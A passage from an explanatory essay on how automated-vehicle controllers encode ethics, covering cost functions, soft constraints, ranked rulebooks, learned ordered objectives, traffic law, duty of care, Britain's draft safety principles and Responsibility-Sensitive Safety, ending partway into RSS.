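In 1938 the psychologists Gibson and Crooks described driving as movement through a field of hazards, and later controllers treated obstacles as electric fields or virtual bumpers that push the car away. These controllers count only the risk to one vehicle. A formula for society would have to add up the expected damage to everybody, from dented doors to deaths, so the car would need to know what each object around it is and how badly a collision would damage or injure it. But a car's laser scanner produces a cloud of points,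 and the software that sorts them into cars and cyclists makes mistakes and may miss which way a person is facing. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that detailed injury calculations are worth much when the car is unsure what the objects are.

If cars that had to hit one of two motorcyclists chose the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive, fewer riders would wear helmets. A controller that scores one manoeuvre at a time cannot account for this effect, which comes from many cars using the same formula.

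Gerdes and Thornton therefore reject using a single cost function for all of a car's ethics, but they still use costs for matters of degree. They also use these costs to express virtue ethics. An automated taxi might put a higher weight on its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and an ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians, in the spirit of a doctor's oath to do no harm.

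### The trouble with a very large weight

An engineer who wants to keep a single cost function might express a duty as an enormous weight, but such weights can make the car's commands abrupt. Suppose the function assigns 1,000,000 points to hitting a pedestrian and 20 points to the discomfort of a swerve, and the car's estimate of the chance of a collision jumps between 0.001% and 0.003% from one camera frame to the next. The expected cost of driving on then jumps between 10 and 30, so the best action changes back and forth several times a second. Gerdes and Thornton compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great that even a tiny probability of it should decide the matter.

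Computers also handle such formulas badly. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, so if every available path has a collision term of 10,000,000, adding 0.3 for rough steering does not change the stored total, and the computer cannot tell a smooth path from a jerky one. The search for the best path also slows down. A simple solver starts from a guess and repeatedly moves in a direction that lowers the cost. When the cost curves a million times more sharply in one direction than in another, steps short enough for the sharp direction make almost no progress in the gentle one, and halving the remaining error there can take about 700,000 steps. Better solvers need far fewer steps, but rounding errors still grow with the imbalance in curvature.

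### Duties as constraints, and what happens when they conflict

A constraint removes the trade-off, and it has the same mathematical form whether the limit is physical, such as tyre grip, or ethical.

Constraints become difficult to apply when they conflict. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child steps out ten metres ahead. Even if the car brakes instantly at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop. Another car is coming the other way, and a wall runs along the kerb. Three constraints forbid hitting the child, the oncoming car and the wall, and every path breaks at least one of them, so the problem is what mathematicians call infeasible.

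Each added rule makes conflicts more likely, and most are much milder than this one. Gerdes and Thornton give the example of crossing a double yellow line to avoid another vehicle.

A soft constraint deals with this through an extra quantity called a slack variable, *s*. If gap(i) is the distance between the car and an obstacle at moment i, and is negative when they overlap, the two versions are:

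hard: minimise J, with gap(i) ≥ 0 at every moment

soft: minimise J + W × s, with gap(i) + s ≥ 0 at every moment, and s ≥ 0

The slack is the amount by which the path breaks the limit, so it can be 0 on any path that respects it.

Whether a soft constraint holds when it could depends on W and on the form of the penalty. Suppose the limit is a lane line, and every metre the car strays across it saves 50 points elsewhere in the cost. With a penalty of 60 points per metre, the car stays on its side. With 40, it crosses for its own convenience. If the penalty is 60 times the square of the distance, the cheapest path goes 42 centimetres over the line, because a small crossing costs almost nothing. Raising that weight a hundredfold cuts the crossing to 4 millimetres and brings back the problem of very large weights. (The figures are invented.)

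Soft constraints also bring back consequentialism. The car follows its duties until they conflict, and then it compares the penalties for breaking them. Gerdes and Thornton accept this and call the result a hybrid. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, had already proposed a hybrid approach because he found no obvious way to encode human morality in software. He expected automated vehicles to crash occasionally even when all their sensors and components were working.

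Another way to combine the two is to let the machine optimise its task only within an ethical framework. In 2021 Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein described such systems for three frameworks: divine command theory, virtue ethics and prima facie duties (duties that hold unless a weightier one overrides them). The developer still has to choose the framework and specify what it requires of the machine.

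### Three rules about collisions

When duties conflict, something has to determine which one gives way. Gerdes and Thornton start from the Three Laws of Robotics by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The First Law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A car that followed it would need a concept of harm and a way to predict it, so they replace harm with collisions:

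1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless that is the only way to keep the first rule.
3. It should not collide with anything else, unless that is the only way to keep the first two.

In the case of the child in the road, a car following these rules hits the wall. It only has to sort objects into categories, which Gerdes and Thornton thought existing sensors could do, allowing for some mistakes. The rules leave out Asimov's clause about inaction, so the car must not cause a collision but has no duty to put itself in the way to prevent one between others. A car could still avoid its own accident in a way that makes a collision between other vehicles unavoidable. Gerdes and Thornton would close this gap with communication between vehicles and further constraints.

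Because the ranking is so simple, it puts avoiding a bruise to a cyclist ahead of avoiding a wrecked car, and would also put it ahead of avoiding a head-on crash between two full cars. Gerdes and Thornton expect unavoidable collisions to be very rare, and think society might accept some worse outcomes in return for a car designed with clear respect for human life.

One proposal is to enforce the order through the weights on the slack variables, but suitable weights are hard to choose. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points per metre of overlap with a pedestrian or cyclist, 100 for a vehicle and 10 for other objects. A path that clips a cyclist by 5 centimetres has a penalty of 50 points, while one that overlaps a car by a metre has a penalty of 100, so the controller clips the cyclist. If overlaps can range from 1 centimetre to 2 metres, preserving the order requires each level to have more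 than 200 times the weight of the one below, and the top level more than 40,000 times the weight of the bottom one. A fixed penalty for any contact would avoid this, but it would ignore how hard the car hits.

### The blocked lane, in simulation and on the road

The blocked-lane simulation mentioned earlier uses the hybrid. Gerdes and Thornton gave the road a shoulder, so the car can brake, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. The code for the lane boundaries determines which option the car takes.

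| Lane boundaries | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints, or a very high cost to cross | Stops behind the obstacle and cannot continue |
| Soft, with a low cost on the left because passing is allowed | Passes on the left |
| Soft, with a high cost on the left because the view ahead is poor | Passes on the shoulder, if that is safe |

In the passing zone, the car is still constrained not to hit other vehicles, so it pulls out only when nothing is coming. A designer could also allow it to use the shoulder only after it has stopped and found no other way forward. Gerdes and Thornton thus forbid collisions but treat the lane line as something to weigh against other goals.

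Their group later worked with real cars. Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) took up the same question in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), reports experiments with an automated vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. The steering controller balanced following the path, avoiding the obstacle and obeying traffic law, and the experiments compared different ways of writing these goals into the controller.

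An early demonstration shows how a compromise between two goals can be worse than pursuing either one alone. NDTV's *A Stanford Professor's Quest to Fix the Major Flaw in Driverless Cars* (2015) describes a test car approaching sawhorses and traffic cones that stood in for a road crew. The car could obey the double yellow line or cross it to keep away from the crew. It veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones. A sum of costs can easily produce such a path, because if every metre beyond the line adds to the cost, the lowest-cost route crosses late, crosses as little as possible and passes close to the obstacle. New Atlas quotes one of the Stanford researchers, who said that passing so close could be "very uncomfortable for the occupant in the passenger seat". A human driver who decides to cross usually crosses fully and gives the workers plenty of room.

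Thornton's thesis also covers a pedestrian crossing, where the car continually estimates the probability that a pedestrian will cross. A policy computed in advance turns that estimate into an acceleration. Thornton designed it in two rounds using value sensitive design, a method that ties people's values to engineering specifications, and tested it on a closed course.

### Ranked rules

A ranking of rules needs no weights. The controller first compares two paths on the most important rule, and uses a lower rule only when the paths tie on all the higher ones. The best-known form for driving is the rulebook, which Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019.

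*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) defines a rulebook as a set of objectives together with a preorder, which is a ranking that allows ties and can leave some pairs unranked. In a total order, every objective ranks above or below every other. In a partial order, a designer might rank safety above both following distance and lane keeping, but leave those two unranked against each other. If two paths are equally safe, but one keeps a better distance and the other keeps better to its lane, the rulebook doesn't rank either path above the other, and the controller needs some other way to choose.

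Chang and colleagues score how badly a drive breaks a rulebook by giving each objective an error weight of 2 to the power *m*, where *m* is the number of objectives ranked below it. In their example, "no collision" comes first, another rule comes second, and two rules, one of them about clearance on the right, tie for last. The weights are 2³ = 8, 2² = 4, and 2⁰ = 1 for each of the last two. Breaking a rule therefore always adds more to the score than breaking all the rules below it, since 4 + 1 + 1 is less than 8. A drive that has a collision and passes too close on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9, and a higher score is worse.

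These are weights again, but they reproduce the ranking exactly because the drive either breaks a rule or does not. Fixed weights cannot do this for quantities that vary continuously, such as collision risk and delay. However heavily a formula weights collision risk, a small enough increase in risk will count for less than one second of delay.

### Nineteen objectives and a test against people's judgement

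Writing the rules as formulas takes as many decisions as ranking them. Chang and colleagues collected 19 objectives from earlier work, including avoiding collisions, keeping clear of pedestrians, obeying the speed limit, staying in lane, reaching the destination and riding smoothly. For each, they wrote a formula and a violation score that rises with the seriousness of the breach. For a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, the score is the kinetic energy that the car loses plus the energy that the person gains. For leaving the road, the score is the area of the car outside the edge plus the square of the car's distance from the edge. They added the distance term because the area stops growing once the whole car is off the road.

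The score for passing too close to another vehicle is the largest breach during the drive, but it could also be the sum of all breaches. If one path comes half a metre too close once and another comes 20 centimetres too close at five moments, the second path is better by the largest breach (0.2 against 0.5 metres), but the first is better by the sum (0.5 against 1.0 metres).

There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order 19 rules, counting partial orders, so Chang and colleagues sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Rules that directly affect people's safety come first, and progress and comfort come last. The order can change with the situation. Progress might rank above staying on the correct side of the road if the vehicle is an ambulance on call, and keeping a distance matters more if the brakes are weak.

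They also give two real examples of a car breaking one rule to follow another. A Waymo vehicle swerved almost into the opposite lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

The default order was tested against people's preferences using the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people compared pairs of possible drives in 92 situations. The rulebook, which was not trained on the data, matched people's preference in 80.9% of pairs. Three statistical models trained on such judgements scored 78.4%, 79.1% and 82.3%. Individual people agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so there is little room for improvement.

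The test left out progress and comfort because the dataset did not support them. Chang and colleagues argue that adding them could not hurt the result, since they rank lowest. But without them, the test has no case where people had to choose between a little more safety and a lot less delay, the kind of choice where a strict ranking is most open to dispute.

When each situation had its own order of groups, with safety always first, agreement rose to 86.0%, and a search through every possible order found nothing better. These orders appear to have been chosen and scored on the same judgements, which would inflate the agreement. In one situation, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favoured swerving away from them, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had moved closer themselves, which a rule about distance does not take into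 account.

The wording of a rule also affected the results. When the rule about the correct side of the road applied only to the car's centre rather than its whole outline, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points.

### What the tested cars did

*ScenicRules* tests driving in 200 common scenarios, half with two other cars and half with two cars and a pedestrian. A selection method picked them from 4,848 combinations so that each one left out is similar to one included. It also has 27 near-accident scenarios based on collision reports filed in California. A language model turned each report into a simulator program, which people usually had to correct only slightly.

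Chang and colleagues tested two simple controllers in the MetaDrive simulator. One followed a given path by correcting its deviations, and the other was a reinforcement-learning policy included with the simulator. They ran every scenario 30 times with each controller, while a search program varied details such as speeds to find failures. Their error value ranges from 0, when no rule is broken, to 1, when all are.

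| Scenarios | Path follower: runs that broke a rule | Path follower: average error value | Trained policy: runs that broke a rule | Trained policy: average error value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, cars only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, cars only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

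These percentages are a poor guide to how often the controllers would fail in ordinary traffic, because the program searched for failures and the 19 rules include minor ones. The error value is more useful because it reflects how important the broken rules are. In the near-accidents between cars, both controllers broke some rule almost every time, but the path follower broke more important ones. In a strict ranking, breaking the top rule alone gives about half of the maximum error value, so an average of 0.470 suggests many serious violations.

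In one scenario, the car drives straight across a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left. It hit the other vehicle in one run. In another it swerved, missed, and ended up off the road on the wrong side. Both runs broke three rules, but the collision counts as worse under the ranking.

Neither controller was designed to follow a rulebook, so the results show that the benchmark finds failures, but not that ranked rules make cars drive better.

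### Learning with ordered objectives

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) tested that second claim in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The same team built the reward with a risk term described earlier, which set its weights according to a ranking but still combined the objectives into a single sum. The new method keeps the objectives separate while the car learns. It ranks safety (collisions and leaving the road) first, followed in order by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

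For every action the car could take, the network predicts a range of possible future rewards for each objective, from unlucky outcomes to lucky ones. At each level, the method builds an ideal from the best value any action achieves at each point in the range, then measures how far each action falls short of it. Two actions count as equal if their shortfalls differ by no more than a tolerance. The invented example below uses three points in the range, with values already on a common scale.

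| Action | Safety if unlucky | Safety in the middle | Safety if lucky | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Edge forward | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Go | −2.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.47 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, "go" drops out and the other two tie on safety. If they also tie on risk and lane keeping, the car chooses the one that makes more progress and edges forward. With no tolerance, braking wins by 0.03 and the car stays where it is. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that they use a tolerance because the network's predictions are noisy, and a strict ranking could keep the car stationary, giving up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance.

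They trained policies in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions without traffic lights using input from a camera and a laser scanner, then tested them at unseen junctions. The comparison policy learned from a weighted sum of the same objectives.

| Traffic density | Successful trips: weighted sum / ranked | Collisions: weighted sum / ranked | Off the road: weighted sum / ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
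| 0.5 | 73.7% / 81.6% | 24.8% / 17.5% | 1.3% / 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% / 67.9% | 47.2% / 31.4% | 1.4% / 0.5% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% / 63.7% | 53.8% / 35.3% | 2.6% / 0.7% |

The figures are averages over three training runs, each tested three times. The weighted policies varied much more from run to run. A larger network trained on the weighted sum succeeded on 70%, 53% and 50% of trips, so the extra size of the ranked network does not explain its advantage.

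Ranking the objectives did not help by itself. When the researchers kept the order but compared actions by a single number summarising the worst outcomes, success fell to 52%, 28% and 22%, well below the rates for the weighted sum. Halving the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 raised success by 5, 10 and 18 percentage points. They did not report results for a smaller tolerance, so the case of the car that stays still remains theoretical.

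A partial order, with risk and lane keeping unranked against each other, did about as well as the total order, at 80%, 63% and 64%. But it depended more on applying the ranking during training as well as while driving. In training, the method normally limits each prediction to actions that survive the higher levels. Applying the ranking only while driving lowered the partial order's results to 69%, 51% and 50%.

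The policy they call their best is also not the best by its own ranking. The total-order version that applied the ranking only while driving had lower collision rates at every traffic density (13.6%, 27.7% and 33.5%). It was still ahead after counting trips that left the road, but a few of its trips ended in neither success nor an accident, which suggests that the car got stuck. The preferred version completed more trips in heavier traffic but crashed slightly more often. The differences in collisions are within the variation between runs, but choosing between the two versions by success rate means giving up a little safety for progress.

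The car crashed on between a sixth and a third of its trips even when safety was ranked first. A ranking determines which action the car chooses given its predictions, but those predictions can be wrong.

### One van, two kinds of objective

Weights and ranks can be compared using a case where a van blocks the lane and a car can wait or cross the line to pass. Waiting adds a penalty of 1 point a second. Crossing the line adds 10 points and carries a 0.1% risk of collision. If a collision is weighted at 100,000 points, the risk adds 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 points, so the total penalty for passing is 110.

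| Expected wait | Cost of waiting | Car with weights | Car that ranks collision risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 | Waits | Waits |
| 2 minutes | 120 | Crosses | Waits |
| 10 minutes | 600 | Crosses | Waits |
| All night (10 hours) | 36,000 | Crosses | Waits |

The weighted car crosses once it expects to wait more than 110 seconds. The ranked car never crosses, because 0.1% is more than zero and no gain on a lower-ranked priority can make up for it. Its passengers may find this absurd after a long wait. But someone has to justify the weighted car's figure of 100,000. With a figure of 1,000,000, the car would cross only if it expected to wait more than 1,010 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

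The ranked car will wait indefinitely only if waiting is perfectly safe. Suppose that standing in the road carries a 0.0001% risk each second of being hit from behind. Over 1,000 seconds this adds up to about 0.1%, so a ranked car that expects to wait longer than that should cross at once. With the same risk, the weighted car loses 1.1 points for each second it waits, and it crosses if it expects to wait more than 100 seconds. The risk of waiting barely changes when the weighted car crosses, but it is the only reason the ranked car crosses at all.

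If a car ranks reducing risk strictly above obeying the law and avoiding delay, the law and delay have almost no effect on its choices, because two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk. A strict ranking works better with rules that are either kept or broken, such as not driving on the pavement.

### Thresholds for risk

If safety strictly outranks every other rule, a car may wait all night rather than cross the centre line at a tiny risk of collision. Designers usually fix this by treating small risks as equal. If all collision risks below 0.2% count as equal, and crossing falls below that limit, then crossing and waiting tie on safety and the next rule decides. If that rule is to stay on the correct side of the road, the car still waits all night. If it is to avoid delay, the car crosses immediately, even to save one second. To make the car wait a couple of minutes and then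 go, the designer needs a second threshold for how much delay counts as negligible.

The choice of threshold is a value judgement, and working backwards from the car's behaviour makes it visible. *Ethics2vec* (2025) describes a method that assumes a car's control law minimises a weighted sum of risks, then infers the weights from the car's actions. In the van example, a car that crosses when it expects to wait more than 60 seconds behaves as if a collision cost 50,000 points, because 10 + 0.001 × 50,000 = 60. No single collision cost fits the behaviour of the car with a threshold. Leaving aside the 10 points for the line, that car accepts a 0.19% risk to save one second, which implies that a collision costs less than 526 points, but refuses a 0.21% risk to save an hour, which implies a cost of more than 1.7 million.

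Risks below the threshold also add up. If a car meets a blocked lane every 100 km and accepts a 0.1% risk each time, these manoeuvres alone cause one collision every 100,000 km, five times the earlier standard of one in 500,000 km. A manoeuvre that exceeds the threshold can also pass if it is divided into parts. Pulling out and pulling back in might each carry a risk of 0.15%, which passes the 0.2% threshold, although the whole manoeuvre, at 0.3%, does not. A controller that decides 20 times a second could divide it much more finely, so the designer has to choose how long a stretch of driving the limit covers.

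The learning method treats two risks as equal if the difference between them is small enough, which creates another difficulty. Suppose there are three ways past the van, risks within 0.2 percentage points of each other count as equal, and the faster option wins a tie.

| Option | Collision risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a long gap in traffic | 0.10% | 90 seconds |
| Take a medium gap | 0.25% | 60 seconds |
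| Take a short gap | 0.40% | 30 seconds |

The medium gap beats the long one because their risks count as equal and it is faster, and the short gap beats the medium one for the same reason. But the long gap beats the short one because it is clearly safer, so comparing the options in pairs gives no overall winner. Abouelazm and colleagues avoid this by eliminating options level by level. The short gap is eliminated on safety, and the medium one then beats the long one on delay. If the long gap were not available, however, the short gap would pass the safety level and win on delay. Removing an option that the car would not have taken therefore makes it choose a riskier gap.

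A limit on total risk over many kilometres would solve the problems of adding up and dividing. The car would have an allowance, perhaps one collision in 500,000 km, to spread over all its manoeuvres. To lose as little time as possible, it should use the allowance where each bit of risk saves the most time. Passing the van when the expected wait is five minutes saves 300 seconds for a 0.1% risk, or 30 seconds for each 0.01%. Turning through a small gap in traffic might save 5 seconds for a 0.01% risk. The car should therefore apply one cut-off to every manoeuvre, say 10 seconds for each 0.01% of risk, so it passes the van and waits at the turn. That cut-off is equivalent to weighting a certain collision at 100,000 seconds of delay, and the ranking was supposed to replace such a weight.

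## Traffic law and custom as part of the objective

Traffic law looks like a natural place to find that cut-off. Legislators and judges have weighed safety against mobility for about a century, and road users already live with the result. A manufacturer could program its cars to obey the law and leave the weighing to legislators and judges. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, J. Christian Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who wrote the 2016 chapter with Thornton, explained that Ford has a policy of always following the law. His later work with colleagues at Ford began with the question of whether that policy should apply to automated cars.

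### Laws that drivers treat as costs

A designer could add the traffic code as a fourth rule below the three about collisions, so that the car breaks it only to avoid hitting something. Gerdes and Thornton thought society would probably accept this but doubted that people treat traffic laws this way. Drivers roll through stop signs so often that Google's first self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions, where they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Traffic on American highways commonly exceeds the speed limit, and a driver would be surprised to get a ticket for going a few miles per hour over. In cities, people cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car and use the shoulder to get around someone waiting to turn left.

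In each case the driver weighs the law against time, safety or the flow of traffic, which is how a cost function works. A driver who covers 20 miles at 70 miles per hour instead of 65 saves 79 seconds, worth about 48 cents at the federal value of travel time. If a ticket costs $200, speeding pays as long as fewer than about one trip in 400 ends in a ticket. (The fine is invented, and the sum leaves out the extra risk of a crash.)

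Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating collision avoidance as a constraint and the rules of the road as a cost. A driver stuck in the left lane behind a car going exactly the speed limit will be just as annoyed if a computer is driving it, and the public may reject automated cars that slow everyone down. Google had already programmed its cars to exceed the limit where doing so was safer.

They admitted that programming a machine to bend the law systematically is unsettling. A person who speeds makes that decision on one road, while whoever sets a weight in a fleet's objective makes it in advance for every road the fleet uses. The fine then works as a fee for speeding. Many people also dislike being caught or feel they ought to obey the law, but a cost function includes neither feeling unless someone adds it.

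By 2022 Gerdes had moved to a stricter position. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, which came out of the work with Ford, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) found no legal defence for breaking a clear traffic rule just because human drivers do. They also see a public benefit in strict compliance. If a city lowers the speed limit outside a school, compliant cars slow down at once, while human drivers may not. They argue that a developer who thinks a rule reduces mobility without adding safety should ask the regulator to change it, so that the public can take part, instead of each company choosing which laws its cars obey. They accept that, in the meantime, such cars may be less mobile than human drivers.

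### An objective as an incomplete contract

A car that obeys every rule still needs an objective for whatever the rules leave open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare writing an objective to writing a contract. An ideal contract would set what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have known for decades that nobody can write one. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out exceptions that both sides intend. The buyer need not pay for rotten peas, and the farmer need not deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

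Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons for such gaps and match them with reasons why designers write faulty objectives. Most of them apply to driving (the examples on the right are not theirs):

| Why contracts have gaps | A similar gap in a driving objective |
|---|---|
| Nobody foresees every situation | No term covers a police officer waving cars across the line |
| Working out every clause costs too much | One flat penalty covers every kind of collision |
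| A court could not check whether a condition held | No term covers a cyclist's fright, which no sensor measures |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Engineers plan to retune the weights |
| The parties expect a judge to settle disputes | Engineers leave the hard cases to a regulator |

They conclude that faulty objectives are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, where many engineers would see a mistake that more care could have prevented.

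Contracts work anyway because courts and shared customs supply implied terms. For example, the peas must be fit to eat, and the farmer knows this before loading the truck. A controller has only the formula. If the formula subtracts 10 points for crossing the line, it does so even when a police officer is waving the car across. A court may decide two years later that the car should have crossed, but the controller has to score the crossing within a twentieth of a second.

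Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between human workers and machines. A human worker has interests of their own and may cheat, while a machine's only goal is the one its designer wrote. They reply that any difference between the written goal and the intended one creates the same conflict. The automated cars that stopped on the motorway ramp to raise the average speed had no interests of their own, but their passengers still got stuck. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on machines that can use law and custom to fill gaps in their goals, as people do, but in 2018 this was only a research agenda.

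### What the duty of care settles

D'Amato and colleagues think that most of what is needed to fill the gaps in a driving objective is already written down. American state traffic codes follow a model called the Uniform Vehicle Code, which requires drivers to stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable" and to keep a following distance and a speed that are "reasonable and prudent". Everyone on the road also has a wider duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and courts work out what this means in appeal decisions and jury instructions. D'Amato and colleagues argue that these sources together form a social contract for driving, and that a car that keeps to it meets its ethical obligations as well as its legal ones.

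Some court decisions are specific enough to program. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the court said that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. Florida courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent, but *Tozier v. Jarvis* (1985) lists three exceptions, including a sudden lane change by the car in front. Courts can also apply the code literally, as when another Florida court held that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop.

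When following a traffic rule would hurt someone, a driver can use the necessity defence, which means admitting the offence and arguing that there was no reasonable alternative. In a 1987 case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody should have to bleed to death to obey the speed limit. In Florida, the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must not have caused it on purpose, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done.

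From this material D'Amato and colleagues derive four principles:

1. The car owes a duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It may break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision if no lawful action would avoid it, keeping the rule would do more harm, and nobody else's duty of care suffers.
3. Otherwise it follows every explicit rule.
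4. Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the manoeuvre that helps it or others to keep moving, provided the risk is not unreasonable.

To put these into a controller, they draw three envelopes around the car. Inside the outermost one, other road users may force it to brake uncomfortably. The middle one marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care. This distance grows with speed and may differ between pedestrians and vehicles. The innermost marks a collision, with a small margin for sensor errors. The controller first looks for a path that keeps everyone outside all three and obeys the traffic code. If none exists, it gives up comfort first, then its distance from whoever caused the danger (but never from anyone else), and finally, if a collision is imminent, the traffic code.

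Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes and returns. If a car is coming, it stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and may hit the pedestrian. The three ranked rules from the 2016 chapter put pedestrians above vehicles and would send the car into the oncoming traffic. D'Amato and colleagues defend keeping the car in its lane with an argument from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that a better overall outcome does not justify violating someone's rights. On this argument, swerving would violate the rights of the people in the oncoming car, who have done nothing to lose their claim to their lane.

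The size of the middle envelope can then determine whether the car hits the pedestrian. Suppose the car could steer round the pedestrian and miss the oncoming car by 0.8 metres. If the duty-of-care distance is 1 metre, the car must brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian. If it is 0.7 metres, the car swerves and nobody gets hurt. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large an envelope removes such options. They describe what should inform the distance, including the grip of the road and what other people can reasonably expect, but give no figures and report no trials.

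When a lane is blocked, whether a car may cross the centre line to pass depends on the wording of the traffic code. If the code allows crossing to avoid an obstruction, the designers may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction and let the car pass when it is reasonably safe. If the code has no such exception, the car must wait behind the van unless the regulator changes the rule. Few traffic cases reach an appeal court, and each decision binds only its own state, so many situations have no ruling.

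In the abstract for his talk *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes argues that society has already answered the question of how safe is safe enough, but that turning reasonableness into engineering terms leaves developers some freedom to differ. His argument holds for the kinds of reasons a car may act on, and it rules out many actions, such as crashing into a bystander to save someone else. Developers still have wide freedom, because "reasonably safe" fits both a car that accepts a 0.1% risk to pass a van and one that accepts a tenth of that.

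### Careful and competent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers.

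The Department for Transport published a draft of ten safety principles on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The first is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and the others include control of the vehicle, hazards, road and weather conditions, predictable behaviour and care around people at higher risk. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments. The department is now analysing the responses, and Parliament must approve the final text before it takes effect, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* from techUK, the technology industry's trade body. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* reports that the government aims to have the whole framework working in 2027.

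Nobody has defined "careful and competent" precisely. When the department asked for evidence in 2025, it received lists of behaviours, such as smooth braking and anticipating hazards, but no clear definition. Members of the public in six workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, in which the car must drive as well as someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have argued about good driving for over a century without finding a framework that brings the answers together, and proposes one called Drivership.

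The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, police records miss some collisions, and the figures would be available only after the vehicle was on the road. The draft instead describes behaviour that an examiner can test.

The tenth principle may be the most useful to someone writing an objective. It requires any human data that developers use for comparison to represent drivers who are sober, attentive and obedient to traffic rules. This excludes the customary rolling stops and slight speeding that Gerdes and Thornton wanted cars to share. The ten principles are not ranked, however, so a designer whose car must cross a line to avoid a hazard has to work out which one takes priority.

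techUK wants the draft principles applied flexibly, with behaviour judged in proportion and in context. But in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, two lawyers at Stewarts, ask for firmer wording. They argue that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard it is meant to spell out.

### Reasonable care as a formula

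The best-known attempt to supply the numbers is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof of safety because they thought testing could not establish it. American drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the car's software.

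No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS aims instead for a car that never causes one. It has five rules:

- don't hit the car in front;
- don't cut in recklessly;
- don't insist on your right of way;
- take care where the view is poor;
- avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three requirements for a mathematical version of these rules. It should match how people understand the duty of care, let the car drive briskly enough to be useful, and be simple enough to check by proof. A rule that forbids a car from ever making anyone else slow down would fail the second requirement, because the car could hardly ever change lanes.

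The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. It assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can and the rear car keeps speeding up until it responds. The distance depends on the rear car's speed *v*, the front car's speed *u*, the response time *ρ*, the rear car's acceleration *a* during that time, the braking *b* that the rear car is sure to manage afterwards, and the front car's hardest braking *B*.

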